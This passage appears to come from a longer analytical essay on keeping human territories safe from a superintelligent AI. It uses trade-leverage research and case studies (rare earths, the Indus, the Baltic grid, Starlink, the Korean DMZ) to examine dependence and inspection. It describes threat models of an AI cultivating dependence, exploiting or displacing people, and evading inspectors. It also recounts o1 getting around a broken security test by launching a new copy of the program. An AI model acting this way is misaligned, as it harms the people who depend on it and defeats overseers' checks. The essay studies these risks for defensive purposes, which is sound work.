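A dominant supplier can also gain leverage by charging less. Clayton and colleagues point out that cheap exports discourage other countries from making the same goods, which leaves them with poorer substitutes if the supplier later cuts them off. An AI that sold insulin to the town below cost might be generous, or it might be waiting for the town's own plant to close. Inspectors would see the same prices in both cases, and the AI would gain the same leverage.

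An AI would have even more leverage if it supplied a territory with several goods or services. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that can threaten to end every economic relationship it controls if its partner breaks the terms of any one of them. An AI that supplied a territory's medicine, computer chips and payment system could threaten to cut off all three to enforce a demand about chips. Inspectors who assessed each contract separately would underestimate the AI's leverage.

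### Comparing how much each side depends on the other

The calculations so far cover only what the buyer would lose. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) also account for what the buyer could do in return. They add up a country's imports from a partner as a share of all its imports, giving more weight to goods that are hard to obtain elsewhere. They then subtract the partner's dependence on the country, measured the same way.

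Suppose two countries import equal amounts in total, and each buys a fifth of its imports from the other. One sells medicine, with a trade elasticity of 1, and the other sells clothes, with a trade elasticity of 5. A higher trade elasticity means that buyers can switch suppliers more easily. The medicine seller's power over the clothes seller is 0.2/1 − 0.2/5 = 0.16. Trade between them is balanced, but the clothes seller is in the weaker position because its partner can more easily buy from someone else.

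Liu and Yang calculated this measure for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with millions of diplomatic events recorded in news reports. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their meetings, appeals and negotiations rose the following year by 38.4% relative to the average, or 18.8% relative to the median. Most of these contacts were not about trade.

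More talks do not necessarily mean more concessions. Liu and Yang could not tell whether the weaker country gave way, because nobody observed what would have happened without the talks. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that a threat and a promise may differ only in their baseline. In their model, the two sides settle before anyone stops trading, much as the town council dropped its tax without a missed delivery.

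Clayton and colleagues have tried to detect unused threats by having AI models read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss pressure that never turns into sanctions. Inspectors could read a town's council minutes for the same purpose, but councillors who knew this might stop mentioning the insulin in public.

Size and unity also affect leverage. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Yang and Liu found that China has positive trade power over every other country. Yang says that the European Union would have power over China if it acted as one country, but that each member is weaker than China on its own. Human towns that negotiated separately with an AI might likewise give up bargaining power they would have had together.

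Countries seem to understand the danger. Liu and Yang studied close elections in which a change of government made one country less friendly to another. Over the following years, the other country increased its trade power, mostly by importing less from the newly unfriendly one. A country can respond this way only if it notices the change, and an AI's goals could shift without a public event like an election to reveal it.

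### China's controls on rare earths

Broad measures of trade can miss small but essential goods. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may hide China's control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. China makes more than 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025). Liu and Yang report that in 2010, during a dispute over fishing rights, China stopped exporting critical minerals to Japan, which relied on China for about 87% of its supply.

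In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including two used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October, it announced controls on five more elements and related technology. The new controls also applied to products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*.

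About a month later, after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year. In exchange, according to the White House account reported by Fortune (2025), the United States agreed to roll back an expansion of its own curbs on Chinese companies. The United States also paused some tariffs and dropped a threatened 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Because each side had threatened the other, nobody can say exactly how much the rare earth controls influenced the deal.

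On 9 November 2026, the day before its suspension of the October rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025. A carmaker planning its spring production can't know whether the October controls will still be suspended by then. If an AI renewed a territory's medicine supply for two months at a time, residents would face similar uncertainty, which would give them a reason to avoid annoying it.

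The rule on foreign products matters even more for a border. A human territory might refuse to buy anything from an AI and import all its electric motors from another human country. If the AI controlled the metal in the magnets, it would still have leverage over the territory. Inspectors would have to trace what went into the motors, because the label would show only where they were made. Total spending would also be a misleading measure of that leverage, since a shortage of a material that makes up 0.1% of a motor's value can still stop the factory.

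### Could trade restrain a superintelligence?

Trade also gives people some leverage over the AI if it wants what they make. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that this leverage could prevent a catastrophe even if the AI doesn't care about human welfare. In Thompson's model, the AI wants zinc, which people own. If their governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's area, so the AI takes less from them to keep them from leaving.

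Thompson then supposes that a single AI controls everyone and nobody can leave. It can take everything now, in which case people will have little reason to produce much later. Or it can tax them, taking less each year but leaving them enough to keep working. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gains in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gains each year from taxation. It prefers to tax if

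*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* is the value it places today on one unit of zinc next year. A patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI will tax people as long as *δ* is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

Even an AI with only one opportunity to take the zinc might not steal it. People could produce just enough for themselves and refuse to make more unless the AI paid in advance, and the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. If buying zinc is worth *E* to the AI and ignoring people is worth *I*, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at least *I*/*E* times as much as zinc delivered now.

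These results do not rule out exploitation. Thompson shows that total destruction is not inevitable, but the AI that taxes people gives them nothing in return. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people, which would feed and educate them only as far as this increased what it could take from them.

Trade can also weaken people's threat to produce only what they need, because the threat works only if they can live on what they produce. A town that had come to depend on the AI's insulin could not hold out for long, while an AI with other sources of zinc could wait. Liu and Yang's subtraction applies here because trade restrains each side to the extent that it depends on the other. The side that could do without the other for longer will usually get its way.

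### If human work is worth little to the AI

Thompson's argument for taxation appears to hold even if people produce almost nothing the AI wants. If *S*, *T* and *s* are all divided by 1,000, the AI still prefers to tax people whenever *δ* is at least 0.78, because the inequality compares only different ways of taking human output. It leaves out what the AI could do with the land and energy that people use.

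Suppose the AI could gain 40 a year by removing the people and covering their land with solar panels. That is more than the 30 it gets from taxing them, so a patient AI would take the land. If human output were worth a thousandth as much, the tax would bring in 0.03 a year, and almost any other use of the land would bring in more.

Thompson's answer is that people could still have a comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at making zinc might leave the job to them and spend its own time designing spacecraft. This is a good reason to employ workers who are already there and use no resources. But people need land, food and energy, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

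Patience leads an AI to preserve useful workers. But if the AI can build machines to replace them, patience makes matters worse for the workers, because a more patient AI will spend more on the machines. If the machines would bring in 1 more unit a year than taxing people does, an AI with a *δ* of 0.8 would spend up to 5 units to build them, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. One with a *δ* of 0.99 would spend up to 100.

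Payment in advance fails in a simpler way. Suppose ignoring people is worth 5 to the AI. If buying their zinc is worth 10, the AI will pay in advance only if it values later zinc at least half as much as zinc now. If buying the zinc is worth 6, that threshold rises to 83%. If buying it is worth 4, the AI won't pay, however patient it is.

But if human goods are worth that little, stealing them may not be worth the effort either. People could then produce as much as they liked and keep it, which is their second-best outcome in Thompson's model. This resembles the separation that mkualquiera predicted, in which the AI moves on to things people have no use for. The low value of their goods would not protect people from an AI that wants their land or harms them by accident, for instance by polluting their water.

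Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to cause less harm, and that they would try harder to do so if the harm were greater. But trying harder doesn't give them more to offer. Suppose pollution does 1,000 units of harm to people, the AI would lose 50 by stopping it, and everything people could offer is worth 10 to the AI. They would want to pay, but the AI would have no reason to accept. Payment would therefore restrain the AI only while people have something it values more than what it would give up by leaving them alone. Mohseni reached much the same result with a model of a division of resources.

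### Why a dominant trader might limit its own power

While people still have something to offer, an AI might do better by promising not to exploit them. Clayton and colleagues found this for dominant countries, in a model where other countries can decide in advance how dependent to become.

To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose a country earns 60 a year using its own payment system. It could earn 100 using the dominant country's system, but its own system would then fall into disuse and earn it only 50 if it had to switch back. Once the country has switched, the dominant country can demand up to 50, leaving it with 50. The country foresees this, bans the foreign system and keeps its 60, so the dominant country gets nothing.

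If the dominant country commits itself never to demand more than 20, the other country joins and keeps 80, so both are better off. Clayton and colleagues suggest that institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly serve this purpose, because a powerful country that accepts their rules gives others less reason to become self-sufficient. Without such a commitment, countries may cut themselves off so thoroughly that they all lose. Thompson similarly suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax, or to a legal process before taking anything, so that people would be willing to produce more.

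The promise works only if people believe it. A dominant country that breaks trade rules may lose partners it needs, but an AI that no longer needs human goods would lose little by breaking its promise. The town could make the promise more credible by keeping its insulin plant open and holding a large stock, or by capping the share of any essential good it buys from the AI. In the example, if the country maintains its own system so that it can earn 60 at any time, the dominant country can never take more than 40, whatever it has promised.

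But maintaining an unused payment system or insulin plant costs money, and the expense would look pointless if the AI had dealt fairly for a long time. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country limits its demands to persuade other countries to stay dependent on it. A considerate AI could therefore end up with more leverage over a territory than a greedy one, because a greedy AI's customers would have kept their own factories running.

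## Case studies: resources and infrastructure that cross a border

Upstream control is control of a resource before it reaches the territory where people use it. Whoever holds the land upstream on a river controls the water in this way, and the people downstream don't buy the water, so they can't switch to another supplier. A town can protect its insulin supply by running its own plant, but it has no such backup for a river. An AI that stayed out of a human valley but occupied the hills above it would control the valley's water, and one that put solar collectors between the valley and the Sun would control its sunlight. Power grids and satellite networks also create dependence across borders, but people can build replacements given enough time and money.

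### India, Pakistan and the Indus

The six main branches of the Indus river system flow through India into Pakistan. More than 300 million people in the two countries rely on the basin, according to Chatham House (2026), a London research institute. In 1960, the World Bank brokered a treaty that gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus itself, the Jhelum and the Chenab). The western rivers carry about 80% of the water, and India may use them only in limited ways, such as for hydropower plants that hold back very little water.

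In April 2025, gunmen killed at least 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance," meaning it stopped observing the treaty without formally ending it. Senior Indian officials vowed that not a drop of water would reach Pakistan, and Pakistan warned it would treat any attempt to interrupt the rivers as an act of war.

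Pakistan would struggle to survive without water from the Indus. *Can India Cut Off Pakistan's Indus River Lifeline?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the Indus system waters more than 90% of Pakistan's crops. Hydropower provides a fifth of the country's electricity, and all 21 of its hydroelectric plants are in the basin. Pakistan's dams can hold only about 30 days of the river's flow, according to the Daily Times article *Report warns India posing threat to Pakistan's water security* (2025).

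But India can't carry out the officials' threat. More than 170 cubic kilometres of water flow down the western rivers each year, and the treaty allowed India to store 4.4. Even if India had built all that storage and started with every reservoir empty, it could hold back the average flow for only about nine days. A dam can delay the water, but to keep it permanently India would need canals or tunnels to carry it elsewhere, and it has built nowhere near enough of them.

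India has more control over when the water arrives. According to the report described in Daily Times, a small disruption at a crucial moment could severely damage Pakistan's harvest. CSIS adds that India could flush sediment out of its reservoirs, silting up the river during the growing season, and then interrupt the flow while the reservoirs refilled. Indian water users downstream of the dams would suffer as well.

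The information India can withhold may matter more than the water. The treaty requires both countries to share data on river flows and construction projects, and without these data Pakistan may get no warning of a flood. CSIS suggests that withholding data could be India's strongest leverage for now. India could stop sending data immediately and at almost no cost, while a large dam takes years to build.

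Missing data also make accusations hard to settle. In August 2026, the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News alleged in *Indian water aggression as Chenab River flow drops by 53,000 cusecs* (2026) that India had stopped the Chenab at two dams and cut its flow in Pakistan by 53,000 cubic feet (about 1,500 cubic metres) per second within a day. Holding back that much water for 24 hours would take about 0.13 cubic kilometres of empty reservoir. That is little compared with the treaty's limit for all three rivers, but it may be more than those two dams had free. A river can also fall quickly on its own after the rain stops. To find out what happened, Pakistan would need the upstream readings, which India has.

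Inspectors in a human valley would face the same difficulty if the river dropped and the AI blamed the weather. They could measure how much water reached the border, but to check the AI's explanation they would need their own gauges upstream, in its territory.

### How matters stand on the Indus

On 31 August 2026, a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that neither India nor Pakistan can suspend the Indus Waters Treaty by itself and that India must still observe it. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court also restricted work on India's Ratle dam, on the Chenab. India may not pour concrete above specified levels until 90 days after a separate expert decides whether the dam complies with the treaty. The court expects that decision in July 2027. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award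 Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) reports that the court had ruled in May on how much water Indian hydropower plants may hold back.

India took no part in the latest proceedings and rejected the August ruling the next day, repeating that the treaty remained in abeyance (News On AIR, *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty*, 2026). The court cannot force India to comply. A former Indian diplomat told Krishnan (*India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, 2026) that the suspension gives India another way to press Pakistan over terrorism. Other experts told Krishnan that this pressure is mostly political and psychological, since India still can't "turn off" the rivers.

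Pakistan protested at the United Nations in November, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan rejects India's weaponization of water* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported that on 20 November, as a Pakistani minister visited Delhi for a forum, India said its position had not changed.

Yet India can use little more of the western rivers than it could before the suspension, because it has no large reservoirs on them, as Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, likewise puts large-scale storage or diversion years away. The head of Pakistan's water authority has estimated that a $60 billion Indian building plan would raise storage on the Jhelum and Chenab from about 15 days of flow to between 55 and 60, according to Dawn's *$60bn Indian plan for river storage raises alarm*. (The official was also arguing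 for more dams in Pakistan, which an alarming estimate would help to justify.)

The treaty's limit on storage therefore still protects Pakistan, even though India no longer considers itself bound by it. Because India never built large reservoirs, Pakistan has some years to negotiate or add storage of its own. If India had built them and merely promised not to misuse them, Pakistan would have been in danger as soon as India changed its mind. The same limit would leave a country less time to respond to a superintelligence, which might finish a dam in weeks.

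India is itself downstream of China on the Indus, the Sutlej and the Brahmaputra, and China never signed the 1960 treaty. CSIS reports that some Indian observers fear China will copy India's tactics. A human territory that shared no border with the AI could still be in Pakistan's position if its rivers began on the AI's land and flowed through another human country first.

### How much sunlight Earth uses

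A far more capable AI might eventually build a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding the Sun, to power its computers. People on Earth would then survive only if the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach the planet, though that gap could be very small.

The Sun shines about equally in all directions, so its light spreads over an imaginary sphere around it. At Earth's distance *d*, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this sphere has an area of 4π*d*². Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is

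π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or slightly less than half a billionth.

This is the cost if the AI steers its collectors so that the gap follows Earth around the Sun. If it preferred not to steer them, it would have to keep Earth's whole path clear. That path is a band 2π*d* long and 2*R* high, with an area of 4π*Rd*, so its share of the sphere is

4π*Rd* ÷ 4π*d*² = *R* ÷ *d* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵.

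The fixed band costs roughly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap, though it still takes up only about one part in 23,000.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point and put the collectors at about Earth's distance. But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches us from its whole face. Collectors halfway between the Sun and Earth would need to leave a moving gap about 700,000 kilometres across to avoid dimming our daylight. The gap would take up about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the sphere at that distance. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed Earth.

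Waste heat would be a more serious problem. If collectors inside Earth's orbit caught nearly all the Sun's light, they would have to release almost all of that energy as infrared radiation. If they released it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from the collectors as it now receives from the Sun. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, that would double the energy reaching Earth and make the planet far too hot for people. An AI that promised to leave sunlight for Earth would also have to promise to direct its waste heat away from Earth.

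### Would an AI leave the gap?

Many people find it reassuring that Earth needs so little. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that they shouldn't. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of it as Earth's share of sunlight comes to $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no particular wish to. (On the same scale, keeping Earth's whole orbit clear would cost about $7 million.)

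Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to help. He compares selling a superintelligence something worth Earth's sunlight to selling Bernard Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault wanted a cookie that badly, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Economic models of trade with an AI lead to the same problem.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would bother to collect the last half-billionth because companies will keep training AI to solve harder problems, and this training favours systems that don't give up. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. A fault in the test had stopped the program o1 was supposed to break into from starting. The model found another fault that let it start a new copy of the program, and it instructed the copy to print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

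The o1 example is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but not that it produces an unlimited demand for energy. A model that works hard to find a password may have no further goal once it finds it. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that an AI with many goals would have an unlimited demand for energy if more energy always helped even one of them a little.

Critics reply that people do give small shares away. Arnault has given perhaps $100 million to charity, about 0.06% of his $170 billion. That share is more than a million times the share of sunlight that Earth needs. Humans also set aside national parks, which take up a much larger share of the land. Christiano, who proposed protecting deliberation from competition, has argued that a superintelligence might care about humans slightly. If it had to give up half a billionth of its income to spare Earth, caring slightly could be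 enough.

Some critics also think Yudkowsky chose the wrong comparison, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose you owned a small company that earned you $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and made billions from it. If you asked him for $77 a year so that you wouldn't starve, he might well agree. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare the outcome with an empty solar system, which makes leaving a gap for sunlight a gift, or with life today, which makes closing that gap an attack.

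Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument answer that generous people still choose their causes. Arnault has given money to causes such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and a stranger who counted on receiving some of it would have been disappointed. An AI that cared slightly about many things might rank humanity below most of them. People also create national parks largely for their own enjoyment, and tend to put them on land worth little.

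An AI that cares slightly about people might keep them alive without preserving their territory. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth. He uses this figure to show that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would need little of the solar system's energy to do it. But the figure also implies that the AI could keep everyone alive in an enclosed habitat with far fewer resources than it would take to leave them a planet with forests and weather.

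Yudkowsky presents the essay as an answer to one claim, that an AI would leave Earth alone simply because space is large. The critics don't defend that claim, but they offer an additional reason the AI might spare Earth, which is that it might care a little. Nobody can check this by measuring the solar system. The AI would give up little by staying separate from Earth, but someone would still have to find out whether it was willing to do so.

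### Three countries on a Russian grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained independence in 1991 and joined the European Union and NATO in 2004. Until February 2025, they still relied on Russia to keep their electricity grids at the right frequency.

The electric current in most grids repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe. The large generators connected to a grid must all turn in step. When people use more electricity than the power stations can supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage, and a blackout can spread. Operators must therefore balance supply and demand from second to second. Operators in Russia did this for the Baltic states through a shared network called BRELL, after the initials of Belarus, Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

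The Baltic states stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022, but they could not safely leave the Russian power system until they could control their grid's frequency without it. Trade figures would not have shown this dependence. The formula for the cost of losing a supplier starts from that supplier's share of spending, so it would have put their loss at zero.

The Baltic states took 18 years to leave the Russian electricity grid. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Baltic states cut energy ties with Russia, but new risks emerge* dates the decision to make leaving a strategic priority to 2007, and the plan to join the continental European grid through Poland to 2018. Systematic preparation began in 2009, according to BB.lv's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026). The work consisted of dozens of projects in four countries, according to the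 Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* (2025).

The grid operators of the Baltic states and Poland invested about €1.6 billion, including €298 million in Estonia, according to the Estonian Competition Authority's *Synchronisation of the Baltic States' electricity system with continental Europe*. That is roughly €260 for each person in the three Baltic countries, though some of the money went to work in Poland. The EU paid about three-quarters of the total. PISM's *Baltic States Synchronise Electricity Grids with the EU*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, reports that people had questioned over the years whether the project made sense, given its cost and difficulty. Supporters were asking for a great deal of money to prevent a cutoff that Russia had never carried out.

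Russia probably also had a reason to prefer an orderly exit. Its Kaliningrad region, which lies between Lithuania and Poland and is separated from the rest of the country, relied on the same network. PISM reports difficult negotiations over making the region able to run by itself.

### Twenty-nine hours alone

In July 2024, the Baltic grid operators told their Russian counterpart that they would not extend the BRELL agreement beyond 7 February 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025). They disconnected from the Russian system at 9:09 a.m. local time on Saturday 8 February. For about 29 hours before joining the European system, the three countries ran as an electrical island, relying on their own power stations while the operators checked that they could keep the frequency stable.

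The Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian power systems connected to the continental grid at 14:05 on Sunday, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. There were no blackouts (FREE Policy Briefs, 2025), and the tests did not affect consumers (Council of the EU). The links to Russia and Belarus are permanently disconnected, according to Poland's grid operator (PSE, *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian power systems successfully synchronised with Continental Europe*, 2025).

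Even then, the connection was officially a trial. European operators monitored it for more than nine months before confirming, in November 2025, that the Baltic systems met the key technical requirements for a permanent connection (Lithuanian Ministry of Energy, 2025). By the first anniversary, BB.lv remarked that the year had passed almost unnoticed.

The weekend of running alone is an example of a disconnection test, a planned trial in which a territory cuts a link to show that it can run without it. Such a test is very useful to people facing a superintelligence, because they learn something about their own territory whatever the AI intends. They also don't need a complete list of what they depend on, because anything they have forgotten will stop working while they can still reconnect.

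Ukraine had been preparing to join the European grid since 2017, according to FREE Policy Briefs. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, it disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian systems for a planned three-day test. Russia began its full-scale invasion a few hours later. Ukraine never reconnected to the Russian system, and it joined the European grid on 16 March. If it had scheduled the test for the following year, it would have started the war on a grid that Russia helped to control.

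A successful test can still give false confidence. The Baltic states ran their power grids alone for one weekend, on a date they had chosen, after years of preparation. That is weaker evidence of how they would have managed through a cold month after a sudden cut. A test also has to last long enough for the loss to matter. A grid without frequency control can fail in seconds, but if a town stops its insulin deliveries for a week and nobody falls ill, it has learned only that its stocks last at least a week. To find out whether its own plant can make enough, the town would have to go without deliveries for longer than its stocks last, and it would need a safe way to end the test if the plant fell short.

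Giving notice has its own risk. The Baltic operators told Russia seven months ahead when they intended to leave, and Russia could have cut them off first. A territory that announced it was leaving an AI's grid would give the AI a reason to act while it still had leverage. A treaty could make disconnection tests routine, so that holding one would not signal a plan to leave.

The Baltic states also had another grid to join, one that serves more than 400 million customers. They still depend on others to keep the grid stable, but these are now allies rather than a country they feared. Their connection runs through Poland, and PSE is preparing another link between Poland and Lithuania to make it more secure. The Stockholm School of Economics also points to recent damage to cables under the Baltic Sea. A human territory leaving an AI's grid could switch to relying on allies only if enough power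 stations and operators elsewhere were still under human control.

### Satellites over Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through small dishes on the ground. Ukraine began using it within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and its army soon relied on it to fly drones and aim artillery. Because SpaceX, an American company, ran the satellites, it could decide where the Ukrainians' dishes would work.

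*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (Reuters, July 2025) cites three people familiar with the order, who said that in late September 2022 Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred Starlink dishes lost their connection. Soldiers lost contact with one another and with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

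The possibility of a cut-off may also have served as a threat. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators, who wanted access to Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied it. The following month, he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" without the system, then promised never to turn it off. Ukraine had no way to hold him to this promise. It signed a minerals agreement in April, but it also needed American weapons and diplomatic support, so the agreement doesn't show how much Starlink influenced its decision.

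Starlink has also failed by accident. On 24 July 2025, a software fault stopped the network around the world for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front. An AI that ran a territory's communications could similarly leave it cut off for hours, even if the AI meant no harm.

The case is awkward for territorial separation because people outside Ukraine could switch off a service inside it. An inspector who searched Ukraine would have found satellite dishes that Ukrainians owned and operated. The satellites were hundreds of kilometres overhead, and the staff who could switch off the service were in another country. An AI could provide the same service without placing any machines or agents of its own inside the border. Inspectors would learn more by asking what each dish depends on than by asking who owns it.

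### Seeing a dependence and getting out of it

| Link | When people could see the dependence | How long it took to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Indus | By 1947, when the new border cut across the rivers | No exit, and large reservoirs take years |
| Sunlight | Always | No exit |
| Baltic grid | Long before 2007, when leaving became a priority | 18 years |
| Starlink | Within months of Ukraine adopting it in 2022 | Ukraine still relied on it in July 2025 |

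The people in these cases knew they depended on someone else, but they often couldn't see how that dependence would be used against them. Pakistan had watched its rivers for decades, but the quickest loss it faced in 2025 was of data. The Baltic governments knew about the frequency problem because their engineers dealt with it every day, though a minister reading trade statistics might have missed it. Ukrainian soldiers knew they needed Starlink, but those near Kherson apparently didn't learn that someone could switch it off in one area until their screens went blank.

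People can also come to depend on a service much faster than they can stop depending on it. Ukraine came to rely on Starlink within months, because it worked well and the war left no time to build an alternative. The Baltic states inherited their dependence and needed 18 years to end it, with rich allies paying most of the cost. A human territory that accepted an AI's help during an emergency might still rely on it a generation later.

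These cases don't show how often such links go wrong. Each is well known because something dramatic happened or people feared it might. About 300 river basins cross national borders, and most of them rarely appear in the news. The Indus treaty lasted 65 years, through several wars, before India suspended it, so anyone who had studied it in 2024 would have presented it as a success. To estimate how often suppliers cut people off, researchers would have to list the links before knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them for the same number of years.

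Even that list would leave out the anticipated reactions that Friedrich described, because when a government drops a plan for fear of its upstream neighbour, there is no interruption to count.

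## Inspection records: what past separations could and could not verify

Governments have been promising to stay out of certain areas, and letting others check that they do, for more than 70 years. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a strip of land that almost nobody may enter. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases from a continent, and in 1979 Egypt and Israel agreed to limit their forces on both sides of their border. Brazil and India have also decided to leave some isolated peoples alone, though those peoples are not party to any agreement and probably don't know about the decision.

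### The Korean Demilitarized Zone

*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) required both armies to withdraw two kilometres from a line across the peninsula, leaving a zone four kilometres wide between them. Nobody may cross the line without permission from a joint military commission. Each side may have at most 1,000 people in the zone at a time for civil administration and relief.

The agreement also froze the strength of both armies in the rest of Korea. Each side could bring in soldiers only to replace those who had left, and could replace lost or worn-out tanks only with tanks "of the same effectiveness and the same type." Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supplied 20 inspection teams, and ten of them worked at ports of entry, five on each side. They compared what arrived with what each side reported, mostly by counting, because the agreement did not let them examine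 the secret design of any weapon.

The counting lasted about three years. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that signed for the southern side, complained that North Korea was bringing in aircraft by routes that avoided the inspected ports. The Command ended the inspections in the South in 1956, and the teams left the North's ports too. In 1957, it announced that it would stop observing the limits on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived the following year.

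The ban on entry has lasted much longer, with lapses. South Korea found four North Korean tunnels under the Demilitarized Zone between 1974 and 1990. In December 2022, North Korean drones crossed the border, and South Korea failed to stop them, then sent its own drones north. The United Nations Command investigated, and Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that South Korea denied that its flights had violated the armistice, calling them self-defence.

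### Balloons and loudspeakers

The armistice forbids any "hostile act within, from, or against" the zone but doesn't mention loudspeakers or leaflets, so someone has to decide whether broadcasting a pop song counts as a hostile act.

In June 2024, South Korean activists launched ten balloons carrying 200,000 leaflets, USB sticks with pop songs and television dramas, and one-dollar bills, according to ABC News' *South Korea to restart anti-North broadcasts in retaliation against trash balloons*. North Korea had begun sending balloons south in late May. ABC News' *South Korea says North Korea is again flying balloons toward the South* reports that they carried manure, cigarette butts and used batteries, among other things. South Korea responded on 9 June by turning on border loudspeakers for the first time in six years. ASIS International's *North Korea Launches More Trash Balloons, South to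 Respond with Propaganda Broadcasts* (2024) quotes an estimate that the sound carries more than 20 kilometres into the North, five times the width of the demilitarised zone.

The United Nations Command called the balloons a violation of the armistice because they could harm residents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *UN Command "Official Investigation into North Korea's Filth Balloons"*. It then reached a similar view of the loudspeakers. *UN Command finds S. Korean cross-border broadcasts trigger trash balloons* (Kim, 2024) describes a leaked South Korean military memo, according to which the Command found three violations by the South: entering the zone, installing loudspeakers there and broadcasting from them. It also concluded that the broadcasts had given North Korea an excuse to launch more balloons. South Korea's defence minister called the findings unacceptable, and the ministry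 described the broadcasts as "nonphysical measures of self-defense." (The Command would not confirm the exchange.)

The memo recorded 6,283 balloons, sent on 27 occasions. The dispute was over the purpose of the broadcasts, which counting could not settle. A treaty banning hostile messages from an AI would be open to the same dispute, because the AI could describe almost any message as a reply or a warning.

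South Korea stopped its loudspeaker broadcasts in June 2025, soon after a new president took office, and the North stopped shortly afterwards. The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026) reports that the South dismantled about 20 fixed loudspeaker systems that August. The Korea Times' *N. Korea to resume propaganda loudspeaker broadcasts toward S. Korea* (2026) reports that Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, announced on 21 October 2026 that the North would resume broadcasting within the month.

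Eight days later, local media quoted residents near the city of Paju who said they had heard a broadcast. A city official said, "We are unable to determine exactly what happened" (*Border city casts doubt on reports North Korea testing loudspeakers*, Kim, 2026). By 1 November, the South Korean military had not confirmed that any loudspeaker was operating (*Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October*, Kim, 2026). On 4 November, *North Korean loudspeakers visible at border, but no broadcasts heard* (Betts and O'Carroll, 2026) reported that observers saw loudspeakers at two places but heard nothing from them.

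Anyone with binoculars could count the loudspeakers, but finding out whether one had played for a few minutes on a given morning would have required a recording. Microphones can easily close this gap, but only because sound from a loudspeaker reaches everyone nearby, unlike a message sent to one resident's phone.

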